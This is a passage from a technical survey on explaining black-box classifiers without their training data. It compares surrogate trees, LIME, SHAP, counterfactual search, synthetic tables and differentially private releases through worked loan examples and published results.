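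Ordinary trees fitted to mixed or uniform queries beat the best constant answer by only about three points on average, but the results varied widely across datasets. With uniform queries, the trees clearly beat the constant on the Titanic, medical insurance, heart disease and housing loan datasets, tied with it on credit cards, and did worse on the three cancer datasets. On both breast-cancer datasets they scored below 40 per cent, while the constant would have scored about 70.

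Soft trees fitted to uniform queries beat the constant on six datasets and reached at least 97.5 per cent on four of them. Marton and colleagues attribute the soft trees' advantage over ordinary trees to their greater complexity, which makes them less likely to leave out a relevant region and so less sensitive to the choice of queries.

To narrow this down, the preprint also tests soft trees that can use only one feature in each question. On uniform queries they averaged 51.02 per cent, far below the 82.82 per cent of full soft trees, and on the two breast-cancer datasets they fell to 31.88 and 28.57 per cent. The advantage therefore seems to come from combining features rather than from the soft answers. If a network's boundary is roughly a flat surface slanting across many features, one question that combines those features can reproduce it everywhere, including places where no query landed.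 However, the one-feature version needed an adapted training algorithm, so it may have scored lower because it trained badly.

Combining features did not help with the credit-card network. One soft tree fitted to mixed queries agreed with the network on 90 per cent of the queries but only 25 per cent of the real clients. It did better than the ordinary tree on the queries and equally badly on the clients.

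The low averages for normal queries deserve little weight, because few explainers who knew what the features meant would choose such queries, with or without rescaling. A value from this bell curve falls between 0 and 1 only 34 per cent of the time. With nine features, 10,000 such queries would on average contain fewer than one with all its values in range, and with 23 features practically none. Most would describe clients younger than the youngest or with payments below zero. The preprint reports that the researchers also rescaled the sampled data to lie between 0 and 1. In that case the queries would be in range but bunch around the middle of each feature, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. Only about one in 10,000 would have an April payment as low as those of three-quarters of the real clients.

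### What eight small datasets can establish

The credit-card tree confirms, with real records and a standard algorithm, that a surrogate can score well on invented queries and badly on real cases. The eight datasets are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Marton and colleagues picked commonly used datasets, mostly from banking and medicine, with yes-or-no outcomes and at most 23 features. All the networks had the same small design. Seven of the datasets have fewer than 1,400 records, and they tested on a tenth of each. The heart-disease scores therefore rest on about 30 patients, and each patient counts for more than three points. The reported standard deviations reflect variation between draws of queries, but not between networks or sets of test patients.

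Marton and colleagues also do not report how well a tree of the same size would do on the eight real datasets if it were fitted to the training records. They include this comparison only for their artificial two-feature example. Without it, readers cannot tell how much of the shortfall is due to the missing data, because some of it may be due to the three-question limit, which would remain even if the explainer had every record.

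All three sampling rules ignore the network's earlier answers and what the features mean, so these results do not show that an explainer without data cannot learn much from queries. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra choose its own queries to audit 32 models that predict death or dependency after a stroke from 25 clinical facts. Astra received a description of the patients and inputs but no patient records. The formulas it wrote reproduced 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs on real patients, and 94.1 per cent for the neural networks, on a measure where a constant would score no better than zero. A formula that Liu and Yang fitted to the training patients reproduced 95.9 per cent across all the models.

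However, the language model's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the formula fitted to patients. A three-question tree is far simpler than either. GPT-6 Astra may also have learned in training what stroke patients are typically like, information that a uniform sampling rule leaves out.

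## Explaining a single decision without reference data

The failed credit-card tree was meant to describe a network's behaviour across all clients. When a client asks only about her own refusal, the explainer has her record and can query the model as close to it as necessary. But the three best-known ways of explaining one decision, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search, still depend on facts about other cases, which their software normally takes from the training data.

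### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, a three-step method that fits a small linear surrogate around one case.

1. **Perturb the case.** The program makes many altered copies of Maria's record and submits them to the loan network.
2. **Weight the copies by closeness.** A copy *z* gets the weight exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from Maria's record *x* and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
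3. **Fit a linear model.** The program picks a few features and finds the linear formula *g* that minimises the sum of weight × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))². The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

For tabular data, the first step needs statistics from the training data. According to LIME's documentation, the software draws numerical values from a bell curve with the training data's mean and standard deviation, and draws categories as often as they occur in training. By default, the curve is centred on the training average rather than the case being explained, so many of these "local" queries describe ordinary applicants. The software also divides each numerical feature into quartiles, four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training cases, and the explanation refers to those ranges.

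The LIME software takes a table of training data, but it also accepts a summary with each feature's mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, values and frequencies. MindSpore, an open-source machine-learning framework, includes code that runs LIME this way, with a single row of zeros in place of the table. LIME can therefore work without training records, but someone who also lacks a summary must invent one.

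An invented summary can reverse the explanation. Suppose the loan network refuses anyone who has missed two or more payments or earns less than €1,500. Suppose also that a quarter of real applicants earn less than €1,500 and half earn less than €2,400. Maria's €1,900 falls between those two figures, where income is never a reason for refusal, so LIME would count it in her favour. An explainer who knows only that incomes run from 0 to €10,000, and assumes they are evenly spread, would put Maria in a range from 0 to €2,500. More than half of the invented incomes in that range are below €1,500, so LIME would now count her income against her, even though the network would approve an applicant with the same income and no missed payments.

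LIME also returns a score for how well the linear formula fits, but it computes that score on the altered copies. A high score is therefore no more reassuring than the credit-card tree's agreement with the model on the tree's own queries.

### SHAP

SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members. The calculation starts with all the applicant's features hidden and reveals them one at a time. At each stage the program fills the hidden features with values from *reference data*, the inputs against which the method compares the case, and averages the model's outputs. A feature's contribution is the change in this average when the program reveals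 it. Because the change can depend on which features came first, SHAP averages over every possible order:

Contribution of feature *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *S* is the set of features revealed before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the average output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest come from the reference data.

Missing inputs have to be filled in because most models cannot run without them. The version of SHAP that works with any model therefore requires reference data. According to its documentation, these can be the whole training set, a condensed version of it or a single reference row, but with a row of zeros, "missing" just means zero. For the loan network, that would mean comparing Maria with someone who has no income and no missed payments.

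The R package kernelshap has a different fallback. If the user supplies no reference data, it draws them from the cases being explained, provided there are enough. This could easily mislead if only refused applicants ask for explanations. If all of them had missed three payments, kernelshap would attribute no part of any refusal to the missed payments, because everyone in the comparison group has the same number of them.

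Models built from decision trees are a partial exception. Unlike neural networks, they often store how many training cases went down each branch, and SHAP can use these counts when it has no other reference data. A lender that hands over such a model therefore also hands over a rough summary of its training records.

### A reason that flips

Suppose a lender measures an applicant's existing debt, *x*₁, and recent credit applications, *x*₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its risk score is *x*₁ + *x*₂, and it refuses an applicant with values (0.5, 0.9), whose score is 1.4. An explainer without the lender's records treats both features as uniformly distributed, with means of 0.5. Among the lender's real clients, the means are 0.1 for debt and 0.9 for applications.

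| Features revealed | Average score, uniform reference | Average score, real clients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 |
| Debt only | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |
| Applications only | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 |
| Both | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |

With the uniform reference, debt contributes 0 and applications contribute 0.4. With real clients as the reference, the two values are swapped. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for linear models, weight × (value − mean), gives the same results. The explanation based on the uniform reference therefore attributes the decision to the applicant's many credit applications, which are typical of this lender's clients, and not to her unusually high debt.

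More queries would not help, because the explainer already has the whole formula. The usual check would not help either. It tests whether the contributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score, and both explanations pass because the average is 1.0 in both cases.

Both calculations are correct, but each explains why the applicant scores higher than a different group of people. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point with the formula *x*₁ × *x*₂ and the case (1, 1). If the reference is (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit, but if it is (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it. These figures come from integrated gradients, a white-box method that moves in a straight line from a reference input to the case and adds up each feature's effect along the way. Access to the weights therefore doesn't remove the need to choose a reference.

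It is misleading to present a comparison with an invented population as a comparison with the lender's clients. An explainer who doesn't know the clients' averages can still make a conditional statement, for example that debt raises this applicant's score relative to any group whose average debt is below 0.5. The explainer can also choose a meaningful reference, such as an applicant with no debt, and name it in the explanation.

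Recent papers disagree about how much the choice of reference data matters, partly because they consider different choices. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs with different reference samples can explain the same decision differently. According to *RelShap* (2026), using the full dataset instead of the training set as the reference makes a negligible difference, as long as the two have similar distributions. That is plausible, but *RelShap* does not consider large shifts between the reference and the training data, and an explainer without records cannot tell how large the shift is.

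*VARSHAP* (2025) reports an experiment in which the data changed only in a region far from the case being explained. Both features had contributed positively to the output before the change, but afterward the first feature's contribution rose and the second's became negative. The same pattern appeared when the researchers explained the true formulas instead of trained networks, so retraining was not the cause. *VARSHAP* treats this as a flaw in SHAP, although a method that compares a case with a population should be expected to react when the population changes.

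One response is to compare each case only with similar ones. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) does this for unusual electricity readings, picking the reference rows that most resemble each reading. This may make the comparison more relevant, but it requires a set of records to pick from.

### Counterfactual search

A *counterfactual* explanation describes an input that is close to the original but gets a different answer from the model, such as "you would have been approved if you had missed only one payment". Finding one requires only queries to the model and a definition of "close", but that definition usually comes from data.

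The library DiCE searches for several counterfactuals at once, each close to the case and changing few features. It normally divides the change in a numerical feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the training values from their own median. Suppose this is ten years for age and three hours for weekly working time. Ten more years then count as 1 unit and ten more hours as 3.3, because working hours vary less. If only the ranges are available, 17 to 90 for age and 1 to 99 for hours, the same changes count as 0.14 and 0.10, so working ten more hours becomes the smaller change.

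DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations without access to training data* shows how to use the software when the training data is private. The user enters the range of each numerical feature and the possible values of each categorical feature. The software then weights all features equally and skips its sparsity correction, which removes unnecessary changes. Users who know the median absolute deviations can enter them too.

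The demonstration uses models that predict whether someone has a high income. They predict a low income for a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education who works 45 hours a week in a service job. One suggestion for changing a neural network's prediction is to make her 90 years old, give her a doctorate and have her work 99 hours a week, while keeping her single and in a service job. The age and hours are the upper limits of the ranges the user entered. For a random forest, three of the four suggestions change her marital status to widowed.

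According to DiCE's page, the results differ from those with training data because the scaling is missing. The user could avoid some of the odder suggestions without any records by entering narrower ranges. But separate ranges for each feature cannot exclude a combination of values that are each reasonable but never occur together.

### Counterfactuals with no real case behind them

A counterfactual can look sensible and still rely on a quirk of the model. Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without the model's prediction changing along the way. An unjustified one lies in an isolated region where the prediction is the same throughout but which contains no such example.

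To look for such pockets, they took each test case and found the nearest training example that the model correctly assigned to another class. They drew random points around the case, no farther away than that example, and kept those the model put in the example's class. They then linked neighbouring points into groups. If a group connected to no correctly classified training example, even after they widened the search, they counted its points as unjustified.

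Laugel and colleagues ran this test on random forests for four datasets and on a second type of classifier for one of them. Between 29 and 81 per cent of the test cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The 81 per cent figure was for records of criminal reoffending, where on average 27 per cent of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified.

These figures show that pockets are common, but not how often a search ends in one. To measure this, the study tested three search methods on the riskiest cases, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On measurements of iris flowers, as few as 63 per cent of the results were justified. On the housing and reoffending data, the share ranged from 84 to 100 per cent, so the methods usually avoided the pockets even where there were many. The type of model also matters, since logistic regression, a simple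 linear classifier, has no such pockets by design.

A companion paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), reports that 17.8 per cent of counterfactuals were unconnected in an example with two features. The researchers had deliberately set that classifier to create pockets, so the figure illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how often it occurs. Both papers conclude that using the training examples remains necessary for now.

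An explainer cannot run the test without those examples. A few real cases with known outcomes would allow a weaker version. Finding a path from the counterfactual to a real case that the model classifies correctly would show that the counterfactual has some support, but failing to find one would prove little.

An unjustified counterfactual still describes the model correctly. If the network would approve Maria at that input, the information is useful to her until the lender retrains the network. Laugel and colleagues are more concerned about users such as doctors, for whom an explanation unrelated to any known medical case could be useless or dangerous.

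### Independent or conditional filling

Even with good reference data, anyone using SHAP must decide how to fill the hidden features. *Independent filling* draws them from the reference data regardless of the revealed values. *Conditional filling* draws them only from cases that share the revealed values. When features are correlated, independent filling produces unrealistic inputs, like the pregnant men in Hooker and Mentch's example.

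Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling, then approximated it with independent filling, which is easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is better than the definition. Their example, put in terms of loans, is a model that outputs 1 for applicants with missed payments and 0 for everyone else, and never uses income. Half the applicants have both missed payments and a low income, and the other half have neither.

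Maria has both, so her output is 1, compared with an average of 0.5. Under conditional filling, learning either feature raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Each feature's contribution, averaged over the two orders, is 0.25, so the explanation attributes half of the 0.5 difference to Maria's income, which the model didn't use. Under independent filling, income contributes 0 and missed payments contribute 0.5. Janzing and colleagues reason that a model's inputs cause its output, so an explanation should report what happens when someone sets one input and leaves the others unchanged.

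Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional filling in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, because independent filling relies on the model's outputs for inputs unlike its training data. They generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features that normally all agree. In 1 per cent of the cases, the outliers, the first five features contradicted the rest. They trained a model that detected every outlier, then counted an explanation as correct if those five features received the five largest contributions. Independent filling failed for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise and for two-thirds when the data had the most noise. Conditional filling failed far less often.

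This happened because independent filling mixed values from different cases, which created new outliers. The test is hard for independent filling because an outlier here is defined as a case that breaks a correlation. The researchers also knew the exact distribution of the data, which gave conditional filling an advantage it would rarely have in practice. Separately, someone can deliberately build a model that makes explanations based on unrealistic inputs misleading.

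Methods that shuffle one feature break the same correlations. Hooker and Mentch instead recommend removing the feature and retraining the model, shuffling the feature only among similar cases, or fitting a surrogate. Retraining is impossible without the training data. Borgonovo and colleagues propose three other ways to avoid unrealistic inputs, but these also require knowing how the features vary together.

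*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. For explaining a bank's refusals, it favours independent filling, which is "true to the model". Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on loan records, ranked each applicant's features by contribution and set the top-ranked ones to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling. However, this result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's contribution under independent filling equals the change caused by setting that feature to its average.

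Chen and colleagues' other experiment concerns biology, where researchers care more about which genes affect an outcome than about one particular model. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional filling identified more of the 40, because it shared credit among correlated genes when the model had used only some of them. They suggest that conditional filling can also help detect a model that has no access to a sensitive feature but relies on others correlated with it.

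For Maria, independent filling seems the better choice. EU law entitles her to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to her data, and an explanation that attributes the decision to a feature the model did not use does not describe that procedure. A regulator looking for indirect discrimination may reasonably prefer conditional filling.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes basing the choice on why the features are correlated. If low income causes missed payments, income should get some credit for the effect it has through missed payments. If unemployment causes both, the result is the same as with independent filling. An explainer may know the direction of these effects from general knowledge but would still need data to estimate their size.

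Conditional filling is harder to do without data than independent filling. For a linear model, independent filling requires only the mean of each feature, which a lender might be willing to publish. For other models, it generally requires complete records, because the hidden features should keep their correlations with each other. Conditional filling also requires the distribution of the hidden features for every possible set of revealed ones, and the 23 features of the credit-card data have about 8.4 million such sets. Chen and colleagues reduce this requirement to means and correlations by assuming that the features jointly follow a bell curve, while Frye and colleagues train a separate model on the data to generate the fillings. The counts stored in tree models are not a good substitute for the data, since Frye and colleagues found that explanations based on them roughly matched those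 from independent filling.

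## Drawing queries from a summary or a private copy of the data

A lender that will not share its records may still release a summary or substitute, such as a histogram of each feature, a formula fitted to the records, or an artificial table that resembles them. An explainer can draw queries from any of these instead of sampling evenly from the input space. How well this works depends mostly on whether the release preserves which values occur together. A release that preserves more also tends to reveal more about the people in the data.

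### A separate distribution for each feature

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree from a network's answers. TREPAN first models how often each value occurs in the training data, one feature at a time. It then grows the tree by repeatedly picking the node, or branch end, with the highest priority:

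Priority = reach × (1 − fidelity).

Reach is the estimated share of cases that arrive at a node, and fidelity is the estimated share of those cases where the tree agrees with the network. Suppose 60 per cent of cases reach one node, where the tree agrees with the network 95 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent reach another, where it agrees 60 per cent of the time. Multiplying each node's reach by its rate of disagreement gives priorities of 0.03 and 0.04, so TREPAN works on the second node first. A node for the six large payers among the 30,000 credit-card clients could never have a priority above 0.0002.

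To choose a question for the node, TREPAN generates extra cases. It draws each feature's value from that feature's own distribution, but keeps only values that fit the answers on the path to the node. If the path is "income below €1,500", every generated applicant earns less than €1,500. An ordinary tree algorithm has fewer records to work with as it moves down the tree, whereas TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases, real and generated, to choose each question. Its questions can be compound, for example whether at least two of three conditions hold.

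Craven and Shavlik tested trees of up to 15 questions on four tasks. The last column shows results for an ordinary tree fitted directly to the real outcomes. All scores are percentages, measured on real records not used for fitting.

| Task | Features | Records | Fidelity | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | Ordinary tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 303 | 94.1 | 84.5 | 81.8 | 71.0 |
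| Promoters (DNA) | 57 | 468 | 85.7 | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 20,000 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Votes in Congress | 15 | 435 | 95.9 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 |

These results are good, but Craven and Shavlik define the task as explaining a network *together with* its training data. TREPAN uses the training records at every node and only supplements them with invented cases. The table therefore does not show how well TREPAN would do with histograms alone.

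Histograms alone can still correct much of the problem. In the debt buyer's case, 90 per cent of clients fall in a small corner square, and about 92 per cent are below 0.2 on each feature taken separately. Drawing each feature independently from its histogram would put about 84 per cent of the queries in the square, compared with 4 per cent under uniform sampling. The surrogate that always predicts "no default" would score only 16 per cent on those queries, which would show that it is a poor explanation.

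### What separate distributions lose

Histograms do not record which values occur together. Suppose 30 per cent of a lender's applicants have both a low income and missed payments, and the other 70 per cent have neither. The network refuses only applicants with both problems. An explainer who draws each feature separately, at its 30 per cent frequency, gets the following mix.

| Applicant | Share of real applicants | Share of queries | Network's answer |
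|---|---|---|---|
| Low income and missed payments | 30% | 9% | Refuse |
| Low income only | 0% | 21% | Approve |
| Missed payments only | 0% | 21% | Approve |
| Neither | 70% | 49% | Approve |

A tree with a single split could use income. The network approves 21 of every 30 low-income queries, so the tree predicts "approve" on both branches. It agrees with the network on 91 per cent of the queries and 70 per cent of the applicants, but predicts none of the refusals. If the tree were fitted to real applicants, the same split would match the network's decision for every applicant.

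A second question would fix this example, but the problem gets much worse with more features. If the network refused only people with ten such problems, and 30 per cent of applicants had all ten while the rest had none, sampling each feature separately would produce a refused applicant in about six of every million queries.

TREPAN's path conditions do not restore the link between income and missed payments. At a node for low incomes, TREPAN would still generate missed payments for only 30 per cent of its synthetic applicants, although every real applicant at that node has missed payments.

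### Sampling from a mixture

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, instead fit a *mixture distribution*, which describes the data as several clusters, each with its own share of the cases and its own bell curve for every feature. Features vary independently within a cluster, but the clusters can be centered on different values, which captures much of the correlation between features. Two clusters would be enough for the example above, one for applicants with both problems and one for those with neither.

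Like TREPAN, the algorithm draws fresh queries at each node, which makes its sampling *active*: the tree built so far determines where the next queries go. The chance of drawing from a cluster at a node is proportional to

overall share of the cluster × probability that a case from it meets the node's conditions.

Suppose the cluster with missed payments holds 30 per cent of applicants and has a mean income of €1,200, while the other holds 70 per cent and has a mean of €2,800. Both have a standard deviation of €400. At a node for incomes below €2,000, multiplying each cluster's share of applicants by its probability of an income in that range gives 0.3 × 0.977 for the first and 0.7 × 0.023 for the second, so about 95 per cent of the queries come from the first cluster. Nearly all the invented low earners then have missed payments, as they should.

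Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with trees of the same size that a standard algorithm fitted to the model's labels for the training records. They measured agreement with the model on held-out records by F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. When the model was a random forest trained on breast-cancer records, their trees scored 0.957 and the standard trees scored 0.945. The scores were 0.938 and 0.890 for a forest that predicts where a wine comes from, and 0.913 and 0.905 for a neural network trained on the same wine data. The margins are mostly small, but invented queries did at least as well as real records. The wine data has only 178 records, while the mixture can supply as many queries as the algorithm needs.

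This result is more relevant than TREPAN's when the training data is unavailable. After fitting the mixture, the algorithm never uses the records again, so an outsider with only the mixture and black-box access to the model could build the same tree.

Such a tree can expose real faults. Bastani and colleagues trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months. They deliberately included the time until it returned, a feature that reveals the answer. They then extracted ten small trees, each from a different split of the data. All ten used the invalid feature, and six tested it first.

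The mixture has no built-in privacy protection, however. A cluster fitted to one unusual client would more or less publish that client's record.

### Altered copies of real records

MUNGE, which Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil proposed in 2006 for compressing large models into small ones, makes synthetic records by altering real ones, without fitting a distribution to the data. According to *Model Compression and MUNGE*, a tutorial with code, it pairs each record with its nearest neighbour and swaps some of their values at random. For a numerical feature, it draws the new value from a bell curve centred on the neighbour's value, and the curve is narrower when the two values are close. Because the paired records are similar, the combinations are usually plausible. According to the tutorial, the output is very sensitive to the probability of swapping and the width of the curve.

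A newer alternative is a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, in which one network generates cases and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018), in *Teacher-Student Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks*, used both MUNGE and a GAN to train a single tree to imitate a random forest of 500 trees. On one task, predicting which web pages stay interesting over time, the forest had an AUC of 0.889, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single tree scored 0.856 when fitted to the forest's answers on the training records, 0.879 with MUNGE queries and 0.882 with GAN queries. MUNGE and the GAN also did about equally well on two larger datasets, although Liu and colleagues had tuned MUNGE's settings on the test data, which gave it an advantage.

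These scores measure success at predicting real outcomes, not fidelity to the forest. The trees were also probably too large to read, because the software's default settings do not limit their depth. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about explanations.

But Liu and colleagues distinguish between using synthetic data to explain a model and using it to learn the original task. When they trained a tree on GAN data for the original task, without the forest's answers, the data hurt or barely helped. A generator that creates a web page for that task must also produce a label for whether people stay interested in the page, and the label may be wrong. When the goal is to explain a model, the model itself labels every query, so a synthetic table of any kind only has to get the *inputs* right.

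Both methods need the real records, so the data holder would have to run them and release the output. MUNGE's output in particular may be very close to real people's records.

### Differential privacy and its budget

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much a release can reveal about any one person. Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Do You Really Need Public Data?*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in a single record. A random procedure *M* satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of outputs *S*,

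Probability that *M*(*D*) is in *S* ≤ e^ε × probability that *M*(*D*′) is in *S* + δ.

The number δ is a small allowance for failure, often less than one divided by the number of records. The more important number is ε, the *privacy budget*, and smaller values of it protect people better. Suppose an outsider knows every record except one and thinks that one is equally likely to be Maria's or somebody else's. If δ is zero, the release can raise the outsider's confidence that it is Maria's to at most 52.5 per cent when ε is 0.1, 73 per cent when ε is 1, and 99.995 per cent when ε is 10. ε is called a budget because every further release from the same records uses up more of it.

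A data holder can satisfy differential privacy by adding random noise to counts before releasing them. The noise in a single count is typically about 1/ε. When ε is 0.1, this is about 10 people, which hardly matters for a group of 3,000 but can hide a group of 12. If the holder divides a total ε of 1 equally among 100 overlapping tables, each table gets 0.01 and the typical noise rises to about 100. Simple averages therefore stay fairly accurate, while rare groups and correlations among many features are the first to be lost.

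Averages are sometimes enough. For the applicant whose refusal had two opposite explanations under SHAP, the only missing information was the clients' average debt and average number of applications. A lender with 1,000 clients could release both averages with a total privacy budget of 0.1 and typical noise of about 0.02. The estimated contribution of debt would then be about 0.4, give or take 0.02, instead of 0.

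Most other explanations need whole records. *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) divides programs that generate synthetic records into statistical methods, which work from noisy summaries, and machine-learning methods such as private GANs. PrivBayes, a well-known statistical method, links each feature to a few others that help predict it, and adds noise to both the choice of links and the frequencies of the linked features' values. Building this model uses some of the data holder's privacy budget, but anyone can then draw unlimited records from it without further privacy loss.

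### Tests on explanations

In *Faking feature importance*, Giles, Hosseini and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of how synthetic data affect explanations. They trained random forests on real tables and on differentially private copies made with PrivBayes and a private GAN, then used SHAP to rank the features by importance. The tables came from US census records, a survey of Costa Rican households and a Polish survey about quality of life. The results were less encouraging than the phrase "better than real", which, according to *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026), advocates sometimes use to advertise synthetic data.

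With ε below 0.4, the rankings from PrivBayes copies resembled the originals no better than those from two crude baselines. One baseline shuffled the features' importance at random. The other sampled each column separately, which destroys all links between columns, and on the two surveys it beat both private methods at low ε. At high ε, the private copies matched the real rankings about as well as a random sample of 1 to 10 per cent of the real records. For the census data, 1 per cent is about 326 people. An explainer with a few hundred real records from people who agreed to share them might therefore do as well as one with a weakly protected copy of the whole dataset.

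The results also depended on the data. In an artificial dataset with five features, PrivBayes separated the two important features from the other three at every budget the study plots, but ranked the features correctly within each group only when ε was 10. On the household survey, it failed at every budget. Some of the best predictors of poverty summarise a whole household, such as its members' years of schooling. PrivBayes treats each person as unrelated to everyone else, so its households in effect had one member each, and a larger budget could not fix this.

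Giles and colleagues retrained the forest on each copy, whereas an explainer would query one fixed model, so their results are probably too pessimistic for our purposes. A forest trained on separately sampled columns learns nothing, because the outcome is no longer related to the features. A fixed loan network queried with the same columns would still refuse the same applicants. The only problem would be unrealistic combinations of inputs, as in the example of low incomes and missed payments.

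Allana and colleagues also retrained models on synthetic tables, using three generators without a formal privacy guarantee. They explained the models with SHAP, LIME and two methods that use the weights. The explanations scored about the same for faithfulness as explanations of models trained on real data. However, these scores compare each explanation with the retrained model, which may have learned different rules from the original. If so, an explanation could be faithful to the retrained model and still describe the original poorly. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 12 percentage points, which suggests that their rules did change.

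*Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) tested private training instead of private tables, using models that several organisations train together without pooling their data. The same feature ranked as most important at every privacy budget except the strictest, an ε of 0.01. This fits the pattern in Giles and colleagues' results, where noise obscured small differences in importance more than clear ones.

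### Tables written from column descriptions

If a data holder releases only the names, descriptions and possible values of the columns, a language model can still write a plausible table from general knowledge. This uses none of the privacy budget, because the model receives no records. Hod and colleagues asked models to write the records directly. They also had models act as experts who list realistic constraints, decide which features influence which, and write a program that generates records accordingly.

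The table below compares the results with the real data. Each score is based on how often every combination of values of three features occurs, and 100 means a perfect match.

| Source of the records | US census | Spanish disability survey | Workplace survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best language-model table | 48.3 | 11.5 | 14.2 |
| Real records from another place or year | 50.4 | 26.1 | 34.1 |
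| Columns sampled separately at their real frequencies | 63.8 | 66.7 | 78.5 |

On the US census, the language models did nearly as well as real records from another place, but they had probably seen a lot of census data in training. They did far worse on the two surveys, whose data came out after the training cut-offs of at least some of the models. Hod and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2024, so current models may well do better. GPT-6 Astra's audit of the stroke models, which also started from descriptions alone, suggests the same.

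Hod and colleagues used the tables for purposes other than testing explanations, including pretraining a classifier before private training on the real data. For pretraining, the order reversed. On the disability survey with ε at 1, a table by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the classifier's AUC by 0.17, almost as much as real records from an earlier year, while separately sampled columns gave almost no benefit. Those columns contain no information about how the features relate to the outcome, which a classifier has to learn.

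An explainer can get that relation from the model, so the resemblance scores may be the better guide here. If so, persuading a lender to publish accurate frequencies for each column would help more than asking a language model to guess them. The language model could then supply what the frequencies leave out, such as that people with low incomes miss more payments. Hod and colleagues' experiments did not test this combination.

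Synthetic data can also mislead when they broadly resemble the real data. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) notes that the same synthetic data may be useful for one task and not for another. *What Fidelity Metrics Miss* (Inoue and Yasutake, 2026) shows this with records of how Japanese pupils study. ReLEAF, the platform that holds the records, releases private summary statistics and has language models write a program that generates synthetic pupils from them. Researchers develop an analysis on the synthetic pupils, then submit their code to run on the real data. In a pilot with 25 such requests, the real data confirmed an average of only 36 per cent of the findings. Confirmation rates differed widely between groups of pupils whose synthetic copies looked equally good on standard measures.

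Inoue and Yasutake tested a property that those measures omit by linking pupils with similar study habits each week and counting the separate groups that resulted. In two of the four year groups, the average count for the synthetic pupils was close to the real one. But the real count varied between 2.6 and 4.9 times as much as the synthetic count over the term. The study tested data analysis rather than model explanations, but the same problem could affect explanations. For example, the credit-card network uses six months of bills and payments. A synthetic table with realistic months but too little change between them would rarely show how the network treats a client whose finances suddenly get worse.

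### Leaks from synthetic data without a guarantee

Training a model on synthetic data does not reliably protect privacy, even though synthetic records describe nobody in particular. Allana and colleagues tested this with an attack that infers a person's sex, race or age group from the explanation of a decision. Training on synthetic data weakened the attack in 48 per cent of cases, by at most 9 per cent, and strengthened it in the other 52 per cent, by up to 27 per cent. Adding noise to the finished explanations worked much better and produced the best result mentioned earlier.

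Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, measured a different leak. They condensed a set of private photographs into a few synthetic ones, trained models on these, and tried to identify which photographs were in the private set. They focused on the most vulnerable photographs and allowed one false alarm in a thousand, a rate at which guessing would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time. When the synthetic images started as copies of private ones, the attack found about 18 per cent of the vulnerable photographs under two condensing methods and between 1 and 2 per cent under two others. When the synthetic images started as random noise or unrelated pictures, it found about 0.2 per cent. Some synthetic images looked almost identical to private ones even though the attack rarely succeeded, so a low score on this test does not prove that a release is safe.

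The figures are for images, and results for tables may differ. Still, MUNGE also starts from private records and changes them only slightly, so it looks like the riskier kind of method.

### Letting the data holder run the check

ReLEAF's second stage suggests a way to do the hardest part of explaining a model without its data, which is judging whether the explanation is good. An explainer can build a surrogate from whatever queries are available and send it to the data holder. The holder runs the surrogate and the model on the real records and returns a single number, the surrogate's fidelity under P.

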